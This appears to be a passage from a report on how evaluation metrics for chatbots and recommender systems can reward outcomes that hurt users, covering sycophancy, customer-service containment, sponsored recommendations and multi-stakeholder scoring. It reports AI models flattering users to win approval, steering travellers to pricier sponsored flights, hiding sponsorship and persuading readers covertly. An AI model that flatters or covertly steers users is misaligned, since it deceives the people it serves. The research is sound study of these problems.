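Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 90% of the weight and approval 10%, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.63. If the split is 60% to 40%, then although nobody at the company wanted flattery, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

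OpenAI's early assessment was similar. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the model did well in automated evaluations and in a small A/B test that tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that this one "felt" slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for launch measured it, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

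The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. User feedback contributed to that decision, so users' opinions were still useful evidence. A person might give each compliment a thumbs up and still find the chatbot tiresome after a weekend. Neither account specifies which feedback revealed the problem, how many people were in the A/B test or how strongly they preferred the new version, so an outsider can't tell how badly the test misled the company.

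OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

### Why people approve of bad advice

People usually ask for advice because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily judge the advice on the spot. Someone who asks whether to leave her job may need a year to find out, and until then, however careful and patient she is, she can only rate how the advice sounds. Her problem differs from that of the user with two selves, who knows she should stop scrolling but can't. A user who asks whether she behaved badly towards a friend is also rating a judgment of her own conduct.

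Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this last kind of question in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 chatbot models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had picked posts where the forum's readers judged that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

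They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real past quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. A preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the chatbot's instructions. One version treated whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated it as the opposite.

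The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version compared with the disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participant's rating | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
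| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

An operator that compared the two chatbots by users' ratings or their intention to return would have chosen the flattering one. It would not have seen the results in the first two rows, which concern how users deal with somebody else. In an exploratory analysis of the messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

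Neither a neutral tone nor the belief that a reply came from an AI did much to reduce flattery's influence on participants' judgments. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery swayed them just as much.

It is harder to say whether flattery left people worse off. In the imagined quarrels, readers of the story had blamed its author, so there was some reason to apologize. Nobody heard the other side of the real quarrels, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. The comparison chatbot was also biased, because it disapproved of everyone. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The live experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can push people's view of a quarrel either way and that they prefer to be pushed towards their own side, but it can't show that they would have judged better without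 a chatbot.

Ordinary chatbots may also flatter less than experimental ones, although Cheng and colleagues checked that their flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 30 tasks and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, rated its deliberately flattering chatbots as more sycophantic than any ordinary model it examined. It also found no substantial trend towards more sycophancy over time, which counts against the fear that training on approval must make each new model flatter more than the last.

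The effects of repeated use may matter more than those of one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks and used a sample that matched the US census. People who kept taking their personal dilemmas to a flattering chatbot came to find human company harder work. The paper suggests that a chatbot that understands people without effort on their part raises the standard by which they judge their friends. A thumbs-up button can't record this harm, and retention might even rise if people who find their friends hard work talk to the chatbot more.

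Some people have good reason to like a supportive chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' own accounts of ChatGPT's flattery. Some had lost confidence in their work when they realized the praise was empty, and others no longer knew which answers to believe. But some valued it as a form of therapy they could afford or get access to, and one described real improvements in a woman's mental health. The same warm reply might help someone who blames herself for everything and harm someone who never blames herself, even if both give it a thumbs up.

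### Customers who give up count as savings

A company that uses a chatbot for customer service often wants something simpler than approval, which is to pay fewer people to answer questions. The usual measure is containment, the share of conversations that never reach a human employee. If $N$ customers start a conversation and $H$ of them reach a person, containment is

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{N}$$

The formula does not measure whether anyone's problem was solved. In the invented example below, 1,000 customers contact a company, which then makes the "speak to a person" button harder to find.

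| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 420 | 420 |
| Customer believes a wrong answer | 80 | 80 |
| Customer gives up | 200 | 300 |
| Customer reaches a person | 300 | 200 |
| **Containment** | **70%** | **80%** |
| **Solved by the chatbot** | **42%** | **42%** |

Containment rises by ten percentage points although the chatbot has not improved, because 100 customers who would have talked to an employee now give up and are counted as "contained". If employees solve nine problems in ten, the number of customers whose problems are solved falls from 690 to 600.

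Suppose each conversation with the chatbot costs the company $0.50 and each one that reaches an employee costs another $6. Hiding the button cuts the bill from $2,300 to $1,700. The cost per solved problem also falls, from $3.33 to $2.83, because the customers who gave up were the most expensive to help. The change looks bad only to a manager who also counts the business lost from the 90 additional people left without a solution. If that loss is more than $6.67 per person, the change costs the company more than it saves, but it is a failure for the customers even if the company comes out ahead.

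Containment is easy to use because the company can read it from its records. To learn how many problems the chatbot solved, the company would have to check whether customers came back with the same question by phone or email, and ask a sample of them some days later whether their problem was solved. An immediate survey would miss the 80 people in the table who believed a wrong answer, because they would probably have said the chatbot was very helpful.

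Wrong answers can also cost a company money. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Air Canada, whose service chatbot promised a customer a refund under a policy that did not exist. After a legal dispute, the airline had to honour the promise. A conversation that ends with such a promise can easily count as contained, because a customer who expects a refund has no reason to ask for a human agent.

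OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) gives the company's business customers better advice, which is to judge AI by the work it accomplishes rather than by how many employees have access to it or use it. By that standard, a conversation the customer abandons doesn't count as work accomplished. The paper also points out that a cheaper model may need more attempts and more human checking before the work is right.

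### Assistants with something to sell

Companies can earn money from their AI assistants' product recommendations. Suppose an assistant offers a traveller two flights, for $300 and $580, and the more expensive airline pays the company a 10% commission. If the flights are otherwise equal and the assistant steers her to the more expensive one, she pays $280 more so that the company can earn $58.

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models on choices of this kind. They set up each model as a booking assistant and suggested in its standing instructions that it favour certain airlines, so that it could put the user first without disobeying. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and amount of reasoning.

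Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). Two people who ask the same question therefore get advice of different quality, though sparing poorer users may seem considerate.

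A model that did well on one test could do badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models least likely to push the more expensive flight, but in another test it failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time. GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender in 71% of trials where the user's request made the lender relevant. An operator can't assume that a model that does well on a test of price will treat users fairly in other ways.

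Users who know about the problem can reduce it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models and tried several requests that an ordinary user could add. The most effective one, asking for a table that compares the options, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. This is easy to do, but few people will think to do it with an assistant they trust, much as few teenagers found Instagram's optional settings.

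Wu and colleagues simulated their users, so their experiment can't show what real people would have bought. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the catalogue to treat as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an assistant based on one of five leading models. The last column shows how well participants could identify the sponsored books afterwards; those who noticed no bias scored zero.

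| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

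Random choice would have led to a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving the list from a search page into a conversation made little difference, but persuasion had a large effect. Labels hardly weakened that effect, and the drop in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Hidden persuasion was less effective, but it still worked much better than placement alone, and very few people noticed it.

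It is less clear here than with the flights whether the readers were worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and nobody paid for them. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those who were persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. They also rated the experience more highly than people who used the search page, though they were no more confident that the book suited them.

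After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of the third or so who had kept it at first. Most stood by their choice, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had created real interest. That is plausible, but everyone decided before reading the book. The experiment shows most clearly that an assistant can move a third or more of its users to whatever product its operator prefers, and that this won't show up in satisfaction scores. The scores might look just as good if the product were overpriced or poor.

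### Where the advertisements are now

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared the official policies of the main chatbots in May 2026 and found no documented system in which advertisers bid to put sponsored content into the text of an answer. Most of the services keep labelled advertisements separate from the answer.

| Service | Policy on advertising |
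|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Advertisements may appear below answers on the Free and Go plans, but not on higher-priced plans |
| Google AI Overviews, Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements come from companies' existing campaigns, with no separate bidding for AI answers |
| Perplexity | Algorithms rank product listings, and advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |

ChatGPT's advertising has grown quickly since it began in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. By 21 October it was available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

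OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see private conversations. If so, the experiments with flights and books describe what could happen if an operator dropped this separation, or in shops and travel services whose assistants recommend the company's own products, rather than what happens in ChatGPT. An outsider would struggle to tell from a few conversations that an operator had dropped the separation, since most of Salvi's participants didn't notice attempts to persuade them.

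Keeping advertisements out of answers leaves a broader conflict, because an operator paid for each advertisement it shows gains from longer and more frequent conversations, even if every answer is honest. But advertising also pays for a service that many people could not otherwise afford. OpenAI lets free users turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages a day.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models the tradeoff for a single company offering several plans that differ in price, answer quality and amount of advertising. Advertising revenue can pay for a more capable model, but advertisements also make the answers less useful or less trusted. The company has to fund the cheap plans without giving people a reason to stop paying for the expensive ones. In the paper's model, advertising can bring useful service to more people while leaving others worse off, including subscribers who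 never see an advertisement. A survey of only the users who see advertisements would therefore miss part of the effect.

### OpenAI's own test of success

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the flattery episode, OpenAI rejected time spent as its measure of success. It said that it cared more about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. OpenAI also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

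Whether people do what they came for is a better criterion than approval, containment or hours of use. Microsoft's researchers would have preferred it for Bing too, but couldn't identify completed tasks well enough. OpenAI's post doesn't explain how the company has solved that problem. It describes measuring whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, but gives no figure for how often they do what they came for.

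OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It argues that its goals match its users' because people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe. This is the convergence argument again, and it has the same weaknesses. Cheng's participants also said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that flattered them. The argument is weaker now than in August 2025, when ChatGPT carried no advertisements, because advertising now also earns OpenAI money from people who never subscribe.

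OpenAI's later announcements report over a billion weekly users, and advertising revenue in dollars. On users' experience of advertising, the company says only that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong". It has built more precise tools for advertisers, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) offers them expanded ways to measure what their advertisements achieve. The company could do something similar for users by asking a random sample, a week after a conversation, whether the advice or the purchase had turned out well. It could then publish the answers separately for users who see advertisements and those who don't.

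## Combining the interests of users, providers and operators in one evaluation

A recommender affects sellers and the company that runs it as well as users, so a survey of users, however good, shows only part of its effect. When an online craft shop starts showing a new potter's bowls near the top of its list, the new potter sells more and an established potter sells less. Some shoppers miss a bowl they would have liked slightly better, and the shop keeps a seller who might have left. To judge the change as a whole, an evaluator has to decide whose gains and losses count, and how to combine them.

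### Whose interests count, and in what role

An evaluation may count the new potter's income for its own sake, as it does the shoppers' enjoyment, or only as a means of keeping customers, who eventually get bored with a shop that has no new sellers. A shop that values her income only as a means will stop helping her once it has enough potters. She may also have a right that the shop has to respect however much everyone else would gain from violating it, such as the right not to be ranked lower because of her ethnicity.

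Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, likewise separate effects on people's utility from effects on their rights. An irrelevant recommendation lowers a user's utility, while a leak of her sensitive data violates her right to privacy. They also count society as a stakeholder, because recommendations affect people and places with no connection to the service. An app that keeps suggesting the same route can harm a wildlife reserve, and the growth of Amazon can hurt shops that never sold anything there and so can't protest by leaving.

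Researchers have taken three main positions on what to do when these interests conflict. Burke makes the operator's utility the final objective. He argues that this utility depends on everyone else's, because a two-sided platform needs both sides to stay. A job seeker who gets poor recommendations may move to a competing site, and an employer whose openings are never recommended may advertise elsewhere. If the operator also values obeying the law or pursuing a social mission, its utility includes those goals too. This position is practical because one organization runs the recommender and has to choose. But users and providers then matter only as much as the operator cares about them or fears losing them, so those who can't easily leave may get very little.

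Milano and colleagues defend weighing all parties' interests together. They point out that online shops often push products that rarely sell, even when their own software predicts that the customer would prefer something more popular. If only users count, this looks like an unexplained bias. An evaluation that includes the shop can list it openly as a benefit to the shop and a disadvantage to the customer. However, a large enough gain for one party can then outweigh a serious harm to another. Milano and colleagues consider only utilities in most of their analysis because designers find them easier to build in, but they say they do not endorse leaving rights out.

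The remaining position sets a minimum standard for serving users' interests and lets the operator pursue profit once that standard is met. *Maximizing profit using recommender systems* (Ricketts, 2009) took an early step towards this by adjusting an ordinary recommender's output for profit while still requiring accurate recommendations. A minimum standard fits what operators tell users, because a list headed "Recommended for you" implies that the items suit the reader, and a shop that fills it with whatever earns the most breaks that promise. However, a standard for users does not protect providers, and it gives operators no reason to treat users better than it requires.

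### A news feed, a job site and a shop

On a news feed, readers want good posts, authors want readers, and attention given to a new author is taken from established ones. An operator that maximizes its own utility will promote a new author while having an audience makes her more likely to keep posting, but may stop promoting her once she would post regularly anyway. An evaluator who weighs all interests would still count her satisfaction, along with the interests of people outside the feed. One of Milano and colleagues' examples is people put at risk when false claims about vaccines spread and fewer people get vaccinated. Requiring a minimum level of reader satisfaction would miss this harm if readers enjoyed the posts.

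The word "user" can be misleading on a job site. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) examines Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency whose software suggests candidates to its recruiters from a database of over 160,000 CVs. The recruiters receive the recommendations, so they are the users, and the job seekers are the providers. A floor for users would therefore protect the recruiters, although the job seekers have far more to lose. The recruiters might be happy with a list of excellent candidates that left out everyone over 50.

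Providers on a job site also compete with each other, because each person shortlisted takes a place that someone else could have had. Recommending jobs to job seekers creates a similar conflict among users, because an appealing job is worth less to each applicant when the site recommends it to more of them. Abdollahpouri and colleagues contrast this with music, where recommending a hit to one listener takes nothing from the others.

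In a shop with paid placement, sellers pay to appear at the top. In this invented example, a shopper chooses between two lamps, and the seller of lamp Y pays the shop $4 for its position. Each amount is a party's gain, after all payments, if the shopper buys that lamp.

| Party | Lamp X | Lamp Y |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper | $12 | $9 |
| Seller | $5 | $5 |
| Shop | $2 | $6 |
| Total | $19 | $20 |

The shop prefers Y because it earns three times as much from Y as from X. An evaluator who adds up everyone's dollars also prefers Y, but only slightly. Requiring that the shopper get at least $10 would force the shop to recommend X, while a minimum of $8 would allow either. The seller of X has the better lamp for this shopper but may now have to buy a placement too, in which case the shop profits from the conflict between the two sellers.

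Burke suggests a different kind of auction for cases where some providers need protection. Providers bid for recommendations in an artificial currency, and the operator gives half of it to the protected group and half to the other providers. If a craft shop issued 1,800 credits this way to help 10 new sellers compete with 90 established ones, each new seller would get 90 credits and each established seller 10. A sensible seller would bid more when a product was a better match for the shopper.

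The three positions can be combined. An operator can reasonably use its own utility to choose among acceptable systems, but a system should count as acceptable only if it ensures minimum outcomes for the people with the most to lose, whether or not they see the recommendations. An evaluator can identify those people only by looking at all the parties.

### From people's values to metrics

Burke and colleagues set out a method for doing this with a recommender that already exists.

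1. Identify the stakeholders. The operator's staff know who receives the recommendations and where the items come from, and its lawyers know which regulators matter. Users and providers can then point to others who are affected.
2. Find out what each group values, through interviews, surveys or workshops, and turn the values into goals. An artist who values recognition might want more listeners for her classical recordings. The evaluator also asks which groups could suffer serious harm.
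3. Choose or design a metric for each goal, and ask members of the group whether its high and low scores match what they would call good and bad results.
4. If a decision requires it, combine the metrics into an overall verdict.

An evaluator may have to go back a step, for instance when the interviews reveal a group that nobody had thought of. Burke and colleagues suggest interviewing people until new participants stop mentioning new values or goals. This works only if the participants are varied, since ten similar people will soon stop mentioning anything new.

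Kaya and Bogers carried out much of this process at Jobindex. They interviewed 40 people, first asking each what fairness in hiring meant to them, then offering a definition and discussing hypothetical cases. They found job seekers by surveying the agency's existing panel. Of the 246 who replied, 30% said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and another 20% weren't sure. Those who said yes most often suspected that their age was the reason, followed by their gender.

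About two-thirds of the 40 people interviewed worked for the operator, ten as recruiters at the agency and 16 in other jobs there. Only nine were job seekers, two of them women. Only five represented companies, because most of the companies the researchers approached had no time or no interest. Such a study can reveal kinds of unfairness that a designer would have missed, but the number of people who mention a concern is weak evidence of how common it is.

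Turning a goal into a metric can go wrong even when everyone agrees on the goal. For a job site, Burke and colleagues propose comparing the chance that a qualified candidate hears from a recruiter:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{contacted} \mid \text{qualified, not male}) - P(\text{contacted} \mid \text{qualified, male})$$

A fair system would have a gap close to zero. Suppose recruiters contact 60 of 200 qualified men (30%) and 24 of 100 qualified women (24%), so the gap is −6 percentage points. The metric is reliable only if the software correctly judges who is qualified. If it wrongly rates 20 of the 76 uncontacted women as unqualified, the women's rate becomes 24 out of 80, which is also 30%, and the measured gap disappears.

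Their example for schools has a similar weakness. They suggest checking whether students who accept more of a system's study recommendations get better final grades. Diligent students may do both, so grades could rise with the number of accepted recommendations even if the recommendations didn't help anyone learn. Separating the effect of the recommendations from the effect of diligence would require an experiment.

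Evaluators who use established metrics still need to consult people. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) found serious flaws in existing fairness measures, some of which are better suited to comparing two systems than to judging one. It also cites studies in which users' ideas of fairness were closer to privacy, inclusion and transparency than to what researchers usually calculate.

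### Rules for comparing whole systems

Once there are $n$ metrics, the evaluation of a recommender $R$ is a list of scores, or vector:

$$S(R) = (s_1, \ldots, s_n)$$

Here $s_i$ is the system's score on metric $i$. The invented systems below have scores from 0 to 100 for users, providers and revenue, where higher is better.

| System | Users | Providers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 60 |
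| B | 60 | 55 | 90 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| D | 58 | 50 | 85 |

The simplest approach is to report the full vector, and Burke and colleagues say that this may sometimes be enough. It rules out D, because B dominates D, meaning that B is better on all three scores. Nobody who cares only about these scores has a reason to choose D. None of the other three dominates another, so choosing between them requires a judgment about whose interests matter more.

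A weighted sum makes that judgment explicit. The evaluator gives each score a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculates

$$V(R) = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

| Weights (users, providers, revenue) | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63.3 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 64.3 | C |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 62.0 | 77.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | B |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 74.0 | 59.9 | A |

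Each of the three remaining systems scores highest under some set of weights, and even a modest change in the weights can change which one does. If users and providers split the remaining weight equally, B overtakes C once revenue's weight rises above about 0.43, compared with 0.33 under equal weights. Two reasonable managers could easily disagree by that much. In the revenue-heavy version, even D scores higher than C, so a ranking by total score can put a system that nobody should choose in second place.

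A hard constraint sets a floor and rejects any system below it. With a user floor of 70, B and D drop out, and the operator picks C because it has higher revenue than A. The result depends on a number someone picked just as much as it does with weights, even though a floor looks more principled. With a floor of 60, B qualifies and wins. With a floor of 76, only A is left.

A soft constraint penalizes a system for missing the target but does not disqualify it. The evaluator could subtract 3 points from a system's revenue score for every point its user score is below 70. B is 10 points short, so its revenue score falls from 90 to 60, and C wins with 70. If the penalty is 1 point instead of 3, B scores 80 and wins.

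Another rule measures how far each system is from the Pareto frontier, which is the set of systems that no other system dominates. A, B and C are on the frontier, so their distance is zero. D's nearest neighbour there is B, at a distance of

$$\sqrt{(60-58)^2 + (55-50)^2 + (90-85)^2} \approx 7.3$$

We can use this rule to identify a wasteful system, but in this example we can't use it to choose between the other three. A distance of zero also means only that nobody has built a better system yet. If engineers developed one with scores of 82, 72 and 72, it would dominate both A and C.

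Finally, software can learn the rule from a panel of experts, who compare pairs of vectors and say which system they think is better overall. If an expert prefers A to C, a weighted sum can explain this only if 5 extra points for users matter more to her than 20 points for providers and 10 for revenue combined. The method's main advantage is that experts don't have to state such trade-offs directly, which few people could do. However, the rule will reproduce the panel's priorities, so a panel from the sales department would probably produce one that favors B.

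### The users behind an average of 75

All these rules treat C's user score of 75 as if it described every user. It could equally be the average of 90% of users at 80 and 10% at 30:

$$0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 30 = 75$$

C passes if the minimum score of 70 applies to the average user, but fails badly if it applies to each group. If A's users all score close to 80, A would be chosen instead when the minimum applies to each group.

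An operator can't check every possible group, and often doesn't know who belongs to which. LinkedIn's approach in *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) is to calculate the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality from economics, for the results of A/B tests. One way to understand the index is to ask what equal score for everyone would be as good as the actual, unequal scores. For $N$ users with scores $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, that equivalent score is

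$$x_\varepsilon = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

and the index is the percentage by which it falls below the average. The number $\varepsilon$ expresses how much the evaluator dislikes inequality (the formula needs a small change when it is exactly 1). With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, C's equivalent score is 73.9, and it still passes a floor of 70. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the score is 68.6 and it fails. The index can warn an operator about a hidden minority without knowing who is in it, but someone has to decide how much the minority's low scores matter.

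When a recommender scores low for some users, they are often people with unusual tastes. Abdollahpouri (2020), in *Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, compared groups of users and suppliers in data on films and music. The algorithms recommended popular items more often than their popularity justified, so recommendations matched users' tastes less closely and some groups of suppliers got an unfair share of attention.

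He also found that the standard measures of this problem are often misleading. In one of his examples, three users each receive two recommendations from a catalogue of four popular and six little-known items. On average, half of each user's list is little-known, but all three users get the same little-known item, so the suppliers of the other five get nothing. An evaluator who looked only at users' lists would report a success for small suppliers, even though only one of them had benefited.

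### What the arithmetic cannot settle

Adding scores together assumes that a point means the same thing for everyone. The revenue scores in the example run from 60% to 90% of some maximum, or perhaps of a target, while the user scores might come from a survey, so there is no natural way to equate a point of one with a point of the other. Suppose an analyst stretches the revenue scale so that 60 becomes 0 and 90 becomes 100. C's 70 becomes 33, and with equal weights B now wins by 71.7 to 59.4. The choice has changed even though the weights and the systems are the same. An operator that wanted B could get it by choosing the scale, without admitting that it had favoured revenue.

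It is also unclear who should set the weights. Jürgen Ziegler states in *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, Bauer, Said and Zangerle's report on a 2024 seminar of researchers and practitioners, that weighting different results is an unresolved problem. He expects the operator to make the final decision, ideally in agreement with the other parties. Burke and colleagues cite research in which practitioners said they usually had little freedom to consult widely, even when they thought it would be valuable. If the operator has to decide, it can at least publish the separate scores and the weights, so that anyone who disagrees can repeat the calculation.

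Providers may learn to raise their scores. Burke and colleagues note that a web search for "YouTube algorithm" finds thousands of pages, many offering advice on how to exploit it. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) cites studies of creators who prioritise what they believe the algorithm favours over what they want to make. If the provider score counts views, it could rise while creators become less satisfied with their work. An operator that explains its metrics helps honest providers understand how it treats them, but also helps those who want to cheat. Burke and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

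Some people never get a score. A panel of a job site's current users leaves out everyone who gave up on the site. As Milano and colleagues point out, several members of a family may share one account, so the parent who answers a survey may be judging recommendations that mostly reach the children. No choice of weights can correct for a missing group, because the group has no score to weight.

### Relevance and profit in simulations

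Two simulations show what happens when an operator balances users' preferences against its own profit. *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Adomavicius, 2017) used a million film ratings from the website MovieLens and gave each film a random profit between $0 and $4, averaging $2. An ordinary recommender first predicted how each user would rate each film. The simulated shop then recommended to each user the ten most profitable films whose predicted rating was above a threshold.

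If every user bought one film from the list, a threshold of 4.5 raised the average profit by about 50%, from $2 to $3, with hardly any loss of accuracy. A threshold of 4 raised it by more than 80% and reduced accuracy by less than 10%. But real customers can refuse to buy, so the researchers also tried a version in which the chance of a purchase fell exponentially as the predicted rating fell. Profit then peaked at a threshold of 4.5, because below that point the shop lost more from refusals than it gained from higher margins. When the shop ignored profit in its recommendations, it earned $1.30 per user, less than at any threshold they showed.

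The threshold of 4.5 is the most profitable setting, and it protects users only as a side effect. If customers became less choosy, or had nowhere else to shop, the most profitable threshold would fall and users would be less protected. The size of the gain also depends on the random profits, which ensured that most users had some films they would love that also earned a lot. Jannach and Adomavicius acknowledge that their profits are synthetic and their customers highly simplified.

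That simulation covered a single purchase. *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach, 2022) simulated 610 customers over 1,000 rounds. In each round, customers received ten recommendations and could buy one item. A purchase that met their expectations raised their trust in the shop, while a disappointing one lowered it, and customers with less trust made fewer purchases in later rounds.

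| What the shop recommends by | Total profit after 1,000 rounds (users' preferences only = 100) | Customers' trust at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences only | 100 | High |
| 90% preferences, 10% profit | About 120 | High |
| 50% preferences, 50% profit | About 120 | Clearly lower |
| Profit only | About 74 | Lowest |

At first, the shop earned the most by recommending for profit alone or giving profit half the weight, but this lead disappeared as customers lost trust. The result gives only limited support to the argument that the long run favours users, because Ghanem and colleagues built the loss of trust into their model. In real markets, people may be slow to notice bad recommendations or have no better shop to go to. Jannach and Adomavicius describe an email experiment by Panniello and colleagues in which recommendations that maximized profit did not immediately reduce customers'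 trust.

The two middle rows matter most for an evaluator. Both shops earned about the same, but one kept its customers' trust and the other lost much of it. A manager who looked only at total profit would have had no reason to prefer either, even though the first was clearly better for customers and probably better placed for the next 1,000 rounds. Ghanem and colleagues recommend monitoring purchases as well as profit, because lost trust can be hard to win back.

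Operators make similar tradeoffs in practice. *Ad-load Balancing via Off-policy Learning in a Content Marketplace* (2023) describes software that decides how many advertisements to show each user and where to put them. The software moved nearly half the advertisements in the first batch of posts down to fourth position, then showed more in the next few batches to make up for the lost revenue. After a two-week test with about 5 million daily users, the company introduced it for all 180 million monthly users. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to respond fully to extra advertisements, so two weeks may have been too short to learn how users would respond to the new arrangement.

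### How LinkedIn gave authors more weight

LinkedIn, the professional social network, has published unusually detailed results from a system that balanced providers against users. People who post there often stop if nobody reacts. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, describe how the company changed its feed to direct more reactions to the authors for whom they would make the most difference. The score of a post became

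$$\text{score} = \alpha\, U + (1-\alpha)\, p\, C$$

where $U$ is the post's expected value to the reader, $p$ is the chance that she reacts to it, and $C$ is the value of another reaction to the author. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In an early version, $C$ was $e^{-a}$, where $a$ is the number of reactions the author could expect anyway.

The numbers in this example are invented. A well-known author expects 5 reactions and a newcomer expects 0.5, so another reaction is worth about 0.007 to the well-known author and 0.61 to the newcomer. The reader has a 10% chance of reacting to each post, but the well-known author's post is worth 0.50 to her and the newcomer's only 0.45. The well-known author's post ranks first when $\alpha = 0.8$, by 0.400 to 0.372, but the newcomer's post ranks first when $\alpha = 0.5$, by 0.255 to 0.250.

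LinkedIn used simulations to find values of $\alpha$ that did not hurt its reader metrics too much, then chose one with A/B tests. For the early version, it picked a value that left those metrics unchanged. In effect, it required reader metrics to stay at least at their existing level and pursued the authors' interests within that limit.

A later version replaced the simple formula for $C$ with a model's prediction of how much another reaction would raise the chance that this author posted again within a week. The company trained the model on a month of data from 100 million active users and found that monthly visitors responded more strongly to reactions than daily visitors.

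As with artists in the music service, an ordinary A/B test on the audience could not show whether authors benefited. LinkedIn instead chose a sample of members and changed their connections' feeds, while the members themselves kept the old ranking. If these members posted more than members whose connections also kept the old ranking, the extra reactions had probably encouraged them.

| Comparison | Reported change |
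|---|---|
| Early version against no weight for authors | 5.26% more creators who kept posting from week to week |
| Later version against early version | 4.9% more people whose public contributions got a response |
| Later version against early version | 3.5% more creators who kept posting, not statistically significant |
| Later version against early version, for readers | Up to 0.47% more people who liked, shared or commented |

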